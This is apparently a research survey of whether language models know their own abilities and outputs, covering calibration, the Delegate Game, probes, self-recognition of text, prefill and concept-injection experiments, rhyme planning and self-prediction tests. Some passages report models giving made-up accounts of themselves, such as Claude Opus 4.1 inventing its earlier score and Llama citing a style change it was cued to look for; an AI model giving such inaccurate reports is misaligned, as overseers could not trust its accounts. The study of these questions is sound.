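Asking a model about particular tasks avoids using the unfamiliar index. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it succeeds, so that it succeeds at 70% of the tasks where it gives itself a 70% chance.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives a probability that each answer is right. It gives 90% for half of them and gets 35 of those right. It gives 60% for the rest and gets 20 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high in both groups, so the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps weighted by group size, is 0.2. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would get by giving 50% every time.

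The model's estimates are still informative, since it does better on the questions where it is more confident. A measure called AUROC gives the chance that a random success received a higher probability than a random failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.65 in this example, where 0.5 means no ability to tell successes from failures and 1 means perfect ability. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would reduce the calibration error to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.65. A model that gave its average success rate, 55%, as the estimate for every question would also be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its estimates would not distinguish one question from another.

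*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's larger base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Models were also asked to write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which worked fairly well. But that estimate is a judgment about the world, which the model could make about anyone's answer.

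The researchers trained an extra output in the models to predict, before any answer, whether the model would get the question right. They compared its predictions with the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia alone, the output could also distinguish mathematics and programming questions the model could answer from ones it couldn't, though its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The predicted probability of a correct answer also rose when the prompt included a document that helped with the question.

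Kadavath and colleagues noted that the model could have achieved this result by learning how hard questions are in general, without learning anything about itself. So they compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data and found that each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### Too confident on hard tasks

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. Several instances of the model then worked on the problems in parallel for about three weeks. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%.

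| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model settled nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by saying 10% every time. It did better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the uncertainty on that AUROC is about 0.1, and the model solved some of the problems with the same argument, so the evidence that it can rank problems is fairly weak.

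Building the list from the model's own estimates also exaggerates the overconfidence. If those estimates contain random errors, a list of the problems the model rates above 50% will include many that it overrated by chance. To measure how well a model judges its chances in general, a tester should pick the problems independently of those estimates.

Models can also be overconfident about tasks they did not choose. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing computer tasks through typed commands. The average estimate exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models' estimates fell less than their success rates did, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

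Variengien's underestimates are compatible with this. A model can believe it is last year's model and still expect to solve most of the tasks it is given. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes how models err in both directions in practical work, answering questions they should decline and calling tools for jobs they could easily do unaided. A tester therefore can't correct a model's self-estimates by shifting them all in the same direction.

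Experience helps some models. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do half of them, and kept earlier results in the context. At the end, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, so a tester who looked only at those probabilities would have missed most of what it learned.

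### The Delegate Game

A model's choices can also reveal self-knowledge, even when nobody asks it for a probability. The Delegate Game, introduced in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), adapts a method from animal research that lets an animal skip trials when it is unsure. Ackerman presented the game at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Ackerman first recorded how 17 models answered a set of science and general knowledge questions. In a game, a model then sees 50 questions and learns which of them a simulated teammate got right. For each new question, the model either answers or hands it to the teammate, to maximise the team's score. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should hand those over.

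Suppose the model and the teammate can each answer half of 200 questions, and their successes are unrelated. With perfect self-knowledge, the model keeps the 100 questions it can answer and the teammate answers 50 of the other 100, so the team scores 150. If the model chooses at random, the team scores 100. If it keeps 65 of the questions it can answer and 35 of those it can't, the team scores 115. The correlation between being able to answer and choosing to answer is then 0.3.

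That is also the highest correlation Ackerman found for any model on any set of questions, after controlling for surface cues. The cues included the question's topic and length, how hard people rated it and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get it right. Without such controls, a model could do well by handing over any question that looks difficult.

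A correct answer on the first test is a rough measure of a model's confidence, because the model may have guessed. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also used the entropy of their original answers. The correlation between this entropy and the choice to answer or delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that some internal signal of confidence influences the choice. Newer models generally did better.

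Surface cues often influenced the choice at least as much as this signal did, and they could mislead. Several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models were also reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had been right every time, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above what the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

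The game has a modest advantage over simply asking models how confident they are. When Ackerman asked models to rate their confidence, the ratings generally followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than the models' choices in the game did. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, it sometimes made up its score from the first phase, giving 22% in one answer and 64% in another.

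Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may not catch every surface cue, and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. A model might also choose without monitoring itself, by picking whichever next token is more probable, an answer or the option to delegate. To test this, Ackerman had the model decide whether to answer before it gave any answer. The effect shrank but generally remained. Nobody has yet located the internal signal that the game is supposed to reveal, and there is no human baseline.

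Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to give a different one. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often than under a neutral prompt. Random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain this pattern on either multiple-choice set. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Success in this game did not correlate with success in the other, so the two games seem to test separate skills.

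### Does a model's own network know more?

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about the correctness of its own answers that other models' activations lack. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. One probe used Llama's activations at the end of a question to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Other probes made the same prediction from Gemma's or Qwen's activations on the same question. If Llama's activations contain private information about its own success, the probe on Llama should be more accurate. The researchers repeated this for each of the three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

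Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If every model gets a question right, such as the capital of France, or wrong, such as a minor footballer's birthplace, a general estimate of difficulty is enough to predict the result, and a model's private knowledge of itself can't improve the prediction.

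An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how this can hide a difference. Two probes predict Llama's result on each question, one from Llama's activations and the other from Gemma's. Llama and Gemma agree on 800 questions. Gemma's activations happen to encode difficulty better, so on these questions the probe on Gemma is right 80% of the time and the probe on Llama 76%. On the 200 questions where the models differ, the probe on Llama is right 60% of the time and the probe on Gemma 45%. In total, the probe on Llama makes 728 correct predictions and the probe on Gemma makes 730, so the overall score doesn't show the Llama probe's advantage on those 200 questions.

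Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now predicted its success better than outside probes did in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It began roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which would fit with it reflecting whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because any model that reads a problem can detect what makes it hard.

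Questions on which the models disagree are especially hard for the outsider, because if Gemma's activations contain a signal that Gemma will succeed, that signal gives the wrong prediction for the other model every time. The gap is good evidence that some signals are specific to one model, but it probably overstates how much they would help on ordinary questions. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it.

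The Delegate Game tests whether a model uses knowledge of its own abilities, but its controls cover what people find hard, and other models may find different things hard. A tester could give the same questions to several comparable models and add their success rates as a further control. If a model's choices still tracked its own successes, general knowledge of what language models get wrong would no longer be a likely explanation.

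## Testing whether a model recognises its own text as it writes

A model could use knowledge of itself while writing, even when nobody asks it about itself. Most research on this tests only whether a model treats text it generated (on-policy text) differently from text that someone else placed in its context.

A transformer processes tokens it generated in the same way as tokens someone inserted, and nothing marks which are which. If a tester copies a model's answer word for word into a new conversation with the same prompt, the activations are the same as when the model wrote it, apart from rounding. But attention can reach the activations at earlier positions, which carry the network's predictions, so the network could compare each token with what it had predicted. It can therefore detect an insertion only if the inserted text differs from what it would probably have written.

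### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey looked for such a difference in the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They measured it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits:

- Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 nats.
- Four probabilities of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 nats.

They expected a model's own text to lower its entropy only after post-training, because pretraining never rewards a model for recognising its own output.

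Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. The web pages also differ from the answers in format and subject, so a closer comparison used answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, written by Llama and by four other post-trained models of 27 to 72 billion parameters. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers whether the answers appeared as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without chat formatting. It was lowest of all when its own answers appeared as the Assistant's turn.

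Llama might simply write unusually predictable text. To check this, G. and Lindsey had all five models read all the answers, and each model had its lowest entropy when reading its own. The effect grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama showed almost no difference on the same answers, but this is weak evidence about base models because the post-trained version had written the answers labelled as Llama's. A better comparison uses OLMo-3-32B, which is available in snapshots from successive stages of training. The researchers tested each snapshot on text it had generated itself. The base model showed no effect. After training on example responses, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only in the Assistant's turn. Preference tuning extended the effect to all three formats, and reinforcement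 learning on checkable tasks made it somewhat larger.

### Surprise as an explanation

A model's own text has, on average, a lower surprise for that model than text from other sources. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. If the program samples from the model's probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities.

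G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise affects what the model does next. They kept a context fixed, added one token of higher or lower probability, and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). With S for the token's surprise, the results roughly followed a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in chats and web pages, and in the base and post-trained models. The constant β was near zero on web pages and strongly negative in chats. With made-up values of H = 1, a = 0.2 and β = −0.3 for a chat, a token as surprising as expected (S = 1) lowers the entropy to 0.7. On a web page, with β = 0, the entropy would stay at 1. A token with a surprise of 3 raises it to 1.1 in the chat and 1.4 on the web page.

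Llama also has an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. When the researchers pushed its activations towards higher surprise, the entropy of its next prediction rose. Pushing them along a representation of entropy itself had almost no effect. So a running signal of how well the model is predicting the text influences how it writes.

That signal can arise without the network representing the text as its own. Unsurprising text makes even the base model more certain. When Llama's base version generated text at a low temperature, its entropy fell as it went on. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may amplify this effect by making the model more confident in the Assistant's turn. The model's text would then be less surprising to it, which would raise its confidence further.

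One result is harder to explain by familiarity alone. The researchers had Llama read conversations in which the Assistant's turns were either its own or came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same formatting. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in Llama's activations when it read its own turns were almost unrelated to those when it read Qwen's. The activations apparently carry more information about the text than how surprising it is. But Qwen-2.5-3B is a much smaller model, so Llama could be responding to a difference in style or quality.

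Recognising the Assistant's usual voice can't fully explain a model's lower entropy on its own text either. When all five models were told to answer as a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Character did have an effect within Llama, where entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the default Assistant.

### Claiming authorship in character

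In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written a one-sentence summary. It gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries at sampling temperatures up to 1. The probability for human-written summaries was 0.16 in one set and close to zero in another. But it was about as high for summaries by Llama's base version as for Llama's own. G. thinks Llama recognised the base version's summaries as something it could have written, which is different from recognising what it did write.

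G. then had the model write summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged the summaries, again as each character and also as the unmodified Assistant. The characters claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's at 0.89 and the pirate's at 0.05. Claims were not always mutual. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries at 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's at only 0.30.

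Two measures predicted which summaries the Assistant would claim as its own. The first was the distance between the model's average activations when playing the character and when playing the Assistant. The Assistant rarely claimed text by characters far from itself, and the correlation between distance and claim rate was −0.88. The second was the entropy gap, which is the Assistant's entropy on the character's text minus the character's own. It had a correlation of −0.81 with the claim rate and 0.66 with distance. We would expect this pattern if the model recognises the Assistant's manner, as the persona selection model would suggest, but it is weaker evidence that the network recognises itself.

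The entropy gap no longer predicted the evaluator's claims when the evaluator was a distinctive character such as the pirate. The pirate's claims instead correlated with how far its entropy on a text was below the Assistant's on the same text. When G. tried other characters in place of the Assistant, the Assistant was still among the three best standards of comparison for seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators. G. suggests that the model compares two explanations of a text, that its current character wrote it or that the Assistant did. The correlations fit this idea, but G. has not tested it by intervening on the model.

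Memorised text shows that low entropy alone isn't enough for Llama to claim authorship. Llama has very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it assigns almost no probability to having written them. It can also name famous human authors from short passages, so it may deny writing a text because it can identify the author.

G. also changed the claims directly by pushing activations in the early layers along a direction linked to entropy. This lowered the probability of "Me" from about 0.99 to 0.05, both for Llama's own summaries and for human ones. The intervention changed how readily the model claimed text in general, but didn't help it tell its own text from other people's.

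### Style and length

A tester who reports only the percentage of correct answers can mistake a difference in how readily models claim text for a difference in how well they recognise their own. Suppose two models are each shown 100 of their own programs and 200 by others. The first labels 30% of its own programs and 20% of the others as its own, so it gets 190 of 300 right, or 63%. The second labels 80% of its own and 70% of the others as its own, so it gets 140 right, or 47%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on own and other programs, is 55% for both. The models are equally poor at recognising their own code and differ only in how often they claim a program.

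*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) applied this measure to five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three sets of Python problems. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Plain accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, while always answering "no" would have scored 67%.

Some models seemed to do much better when they had to pick their own program from a pair. Claude Haiku picked correctly 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Haiku's programs were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. Most models claimed whichever program was longer and better documented.

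Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out comments and other documentation, standardised the formatting and renamed the variables, without changing what the programs did. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to about chance, and the other two followed a remaining difference in length. A classifier trained for the purpose could still tell most of the authors apart, so the programs still carried information about who had written them that the models weren't using when asked. The study covered only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether their entropy differed on their own code.

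Sometimes a model could tell two authors' styles apart but consistently attached the wrong names. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' cognitive abilities, tests these two skills separately. It shows a model one passage by a human and one by the model itself, labelled as the work of two unnamed authors. In one task, the model has to identify which author it is. In another, it has to match new passages to the same two authors, which doesn't require knowing who either of them is.

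The prompt can also reveal the answer. In an early version of one of their tests, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the authors' names in the same order as the programs, and most models scored between 86% and 99% by following that order. They now randomise the order.

To find out how much of an entropy difference comes from style, a tester could train a second model to imitate the first. Suppose the first model's entropy is 0.30 nats on its own answers and 0.60 on the second model's. The tester fine-tunes the second model on thousands of the first model's answers, and the first model's entropy on the second's new answers falls to 0.35. Five-sixths of the original difference then came from features that another model can copy. The remaining 0.05 might only reflect imperfect imitation, since a perfect imitation would leave nothing in the text to recognise. To show that a model uses something besides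 the text, researchers have to change its activations while keeping the text the same.

### Checking an answer against an intention

Post-trained models often settle on a topic before they write the first word. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The post-trained model chose the same topic far more consistently than the base model.

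They then supplied the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. For example, they put "Haggis is" after either the open request or a request to describe haggis. The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request in all eight domains. The base model's entropy was lower after the open request. The researchers suggest that the supplied opening narrows the base model's predictions but conflicts with a topic the post-trained model had already selected.

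Llama could also report some of these insertions. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the opening of its answer, then had it finish the answer and judge whether the opening was inserted. In five domains, it gave the verdict "inserted" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored activations at the open request with those from the specific one, leaving the answer unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of these domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse replacement made Llama judge that openings it had written were inserted, in all eight domains for at least some timings.

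The replacement worked even after Llama had finished answering and was about to give its verdict. It was just as effective without the part that overlapped with the representations of surprise and entropy. So Llama's verdicts and its lower entropy on its own text seem to depend on different mechanisms. Its stated reasons for a verdict may have little to do with either mechanism. In one transcript, Llama explained its verdict on an inserted opening by citing phrasing "more poetic than my usual tone", after instructions that had told it to look for changes of style.

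G. and Lindsey interpret the replaced activations as the model's stored intention. But these activations come from a different request and also carry that request's words. With them in place, the network in effect has a request to describe haggis and a matching answer. Anyone reading the two would find nothing wrong with the opening, even without access to the model's intentions.

Lindsey's experiment with inserted replies avoids this problem by adding only a concept. The experimenter shows Claude a sentence, for example about a crooked painting, and asks what word comes to mind, then fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. When asked whether it meant to say that word or said it by accident, Claude usually says it was an accident.

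Lindsey next added the activation pattern for "bread" at the position of the sentence, before the reply, a technique called concept injection. To get the pattern, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" significantly less often. It sometimes also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

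Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with three checks:

- Injecting the pattern for a different word shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect.
- Injecting "bread" after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the timing matters.
- Asking Claude to copy out the sentence shows whether the injection has overwritten what it read.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models using each one's best combination of layer and injection strength, which tends to exaggerate the effects.

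Lindsey concludes that some models judge whether a reply was their own by checking what they had computed before it, rather than by working out after the fact what they would have said. This is the best evidence here that a model uses its own earlier activations, as well as the text, to make that judgement. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word that appeared with the word the network had predicted.

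In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) criticise a related experiment in which models try to detect injected concepts. They argue that the models may only be detecting that something is irregular. They did not test inserted replies, and their objection doesn't explain the result with those replies, because injecting a concept adds a second irregularity yet makes Claude less likely to say that something went wrong.

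Singh and colleagues, like Lindsey, require a model to represent its own states and not merely use them, but Lindsey's experiment doesn't establish that Claude does this. A network could pass the test by matching "bread" in the reply to "bread" at an earlier position, without representing either one as its intention. The injection might also make the sentence seem to be about bread, even though Claude can still copy the sentence correctly. A further control would be to present the exchange as another assistant's and ask whether that assistant meant to say "bread". If the injection raised the rate of "yes" just as much, Claude would be judging whether the word fits the sentence, not what it had intended.

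When insertions are more natural, a model can use many other cues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted replies that contradicted models' stable preferences on harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged a minority of the insertions and none of the untouched replies. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether it said the text was not its own, while a contradicted preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A model with a stable preference can therefore correct an inserted reply without recognising that it was inserted. In programming transcripts, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work, and hidden formatting marks also affected the answers.

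### Planning a rhyme

To compare a reply with what it had been about to say, a model must represent words before it writes them. Research on rhyming verse shows that a model can do this a whole line ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

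*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the evidence that Haiku chose its rhyme word before writing the line. Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so either their tools missed some or Haiku doesn't always plan.

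Results from open models differ on how common this planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a pattern for a new rhyme at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that a similar intervention changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. But these models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme when the line kept its original words, so they apparently weren't choosing the earlier words to lead up to it.

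In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Jacopin tested four models with no more than 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyme word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku result extends but does not refute it.

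Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Adding a rhyme shows that a model can use such information when a researcher supplies it, while replacing the activations tests whether the model normally relies on that position.

Even clear planning would not show that a model represents itself as the one planning. A satnav plans a whole route without any model of itself. Poets often choose a rhyme before they finish a line, so a base model can predict their poems better by anticipating the rhyme, whoever the poet is. The features for "rabbit" at the line break represent how the poem will probably end. To model itself as the planner, the network would also have to represent that it will write that ending and could choose another.

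To look for this, researchers could give a model the same first line twice, once where it will write the second line and once where the user will. Suppose the features at the line break favour "rabbit" over "habit" by 90 to 10 when the model is about to write and by 60 to 40 when the user is. That would suggest the model settles on its own rhyme but only predicts the user's. But the model might just be more certain in the Assistant's turn, whatever it is writing. To check, the researchers would have to find the activations that represent who is speaking, switch them without changing the text, and see whether the plan changes too. They would also have to repeat the switch on passages where the next word involves no planning, to see how much of the change is a general rise in certainty.

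## Comparing a model's predictions of itself with an outsider's

In self-prediction, a model predicts something about its answer to a prompt without producing that answer. A tester can check the prediction by running the model on the prompt. But a correct prediction may not require self-knowledge. Nearly every model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so any of them could predict that answer for the others. Researchers therefore compare a model's predictions of itself with those of an outsider, usually a second model trained on the same evidence.

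### The standard test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether model A predicts itself better than model B predicts A.

1. The tester gives A thousands of prompts that different models answer differently, such as "What is the next animal: sheep, lion, cow?", and records A's answers at a temperature of 0, where the program always picks the most probable token.
2. The tester works out a simple property of each answer. If A says "horse", the second letter is "o".
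3. The tester turns each prompt into a hypothetical question, such as "Suppose you were asked for the next animal after sheep, lion and cow. What would be the second letter of your response?", and fine-tunes A to give the recorded letter.
4. This fine-tuning slightly changes how A behaves, so the tester records A's answers again and fine-tunes B on the new record.
5. Both models answer hypothetical questions about new kinds of prompt, and the tester compares their predictions with what A actually does.

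The questions ask for a property because A could predict a whole answer by ignoring the words around the prompt and simply answering it. The tester also forbids written reasoning, since A could write "horse" and read off the letter. A's advantage is then

acc(A predicts A) − acc(B predicts A)

where acc is the share of correct predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 test prompts, and the most common second letter in A's answers is "o", on 300 of them. Guessing "o" every time would score 30%. A predicts itself with 48% accuracy and B predicts A with 35%, so the advantage is 13 percentage points. If only A was right on 230 prompts and only B on 100, the standard error of the advantage is about 1.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. B's 5 points above the majority guess suggest that it learned something about A from the examples.

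Comparing two predictors can mislead without the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, because one bad predictor can beat another. For example, if 80% of model A's numerical answers are even, A might predict whether its answers are odd or even with 75% accuracy, while an outsider, B, predicts them with 60%. A has a 15-point advantage, but both do worse than always guessing "even", which is right 80% of the time.

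A may also be better than B at this kind of question in general, so the tester repeats the test with the roles swapped. Suppose B predicts itself with 45% accuracy and A predicts B with 36%, giving B an advantage of 9 points, compared with A's 13. If general skill adds the same amount whichever model is the target, A's greater skill raises A's advantage and lowers B's by the same amount. The average of the two advantages, 11 points, then comes from predicting oneself, and the remaining 2 points of A's advantage come from its greater skill.

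### *Looking Inward*

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Looking Inward* on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They trained each model on about 30,000 examples from six datasets, which included Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, and dilemmas about wealth and power. They then tested the models on six other datasets, such as sequences of animals and dilemmas about survival. In both training and testing, the models predicted the same properties of an answer, including particular letters and words, whether a number would be even, and which side the model would take in a dilemma. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison for forecasts of correctness.

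Before training, the models did about as well as the majority guess. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of that gain may only reflect the model becoming more willing to answer. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. The comparison with outsiders doesn't have this problem, since nearly all the trained models' answers followed the instructions.

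| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Outsider's accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) | 12.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) | 13.7 points |

The first two rows compare the same pair of models with the roles swapped, and their average gives self-prediction an advantage of about 15 points. Llama's greater skill at the task would account for 2 points. GPT-4o is the more capable model overall, so general ability can't explain why Llama beat it. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

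The outsiders had enough examples. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Another worry was that the questions addressed the outsider as "you" while asking about a different model. In the published version of the paper, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) replaced "you" with "another model" for GPT-4o's predictions of GPT-4, and its accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, to 35.7%.

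The trained models were also good at estimating how likely their alternative answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model names the next animal as "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast of the second letter would give "a" a 70% chance. On animal sequences, Llama's forecasts had an average error of 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, made the same forecasts with an average error of 21.3.

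The researchers then took the copy of GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. On new prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answer, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. When it predicted which side it would take in a dilemma, the figures were 76% and 24%. If the model had been relying on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

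The method failed when the answer was long. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Even in short answers, accuracy fell quickly from one word to the next. GPT-4o correctly predicted its first word 62% of the time, its second 15% and its third 9%.

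On another task, the models predicted themselves accurately but no better than an outsider did. Llama learned to predict whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, and it reached 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. Anyone who had tested only Llama could easily have taken its score as evidence of introspection. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, or help two copies of a model coordinate without communicating.

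### Is the model only answering the question?

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones, without writing the word. This would explain the failures, because a model can't compose a whole film review in a single pass through its layers.

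Critics object that this is hardly introspection, because fine-tuning may only have taught A to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next animal?" A would then choose an animal without writing it down, much as models can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". If so, neither model needs to represent itself. A's prediction matches its behaviour because the same network chose the animal both times, while B chooses its own animal and is right only when that animal has the same second letter as A's.

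Binder and colleagues reply that a model can't succeed just by repeating its answer, because it has to compute the answer and then a property of that answer. They also count self-simulation as introspection. They define a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model does not report when given the first model's training data and the same question. In practice, they gave the outside model examples of the first model's behaviour instead of its training data, and they treat the two as roughly equivalent.

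This reply shows that the task isn't trivial, but neither it nor the other results answer the objection about what the network represents. If fine-tuning makes A choose different animals, the letters it predicts will change too. If the network weighs several animals at once, it can add up the probabilities of their second letters. Predictions about long answers would be a better test. Someone who hates violent films can predict that they would give one a bad review, without composing the review, because they know a general fact about their taste. The models mostly failed at predictions of this kind. *Looking Inward* is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to compute what it would say, but little evidence that it has a stored description of how it behaves.

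### A model is most similar to itself

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises a different objection. Models might predict each other better the more alike they are. Since every model is most like itself, it would then be its own best predictor even without any special access to itself.

They tested this on grammar, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. For a pair of sentences S1 and S2 that differ slightly, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", the model's own preference is

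ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. A second score, ΔMeta, measures the preference the model expresses when someone asks which sentence is better English. It is the log probability of choosing S1 minus that of choosing S2, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If A can introspect, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a very similar model.

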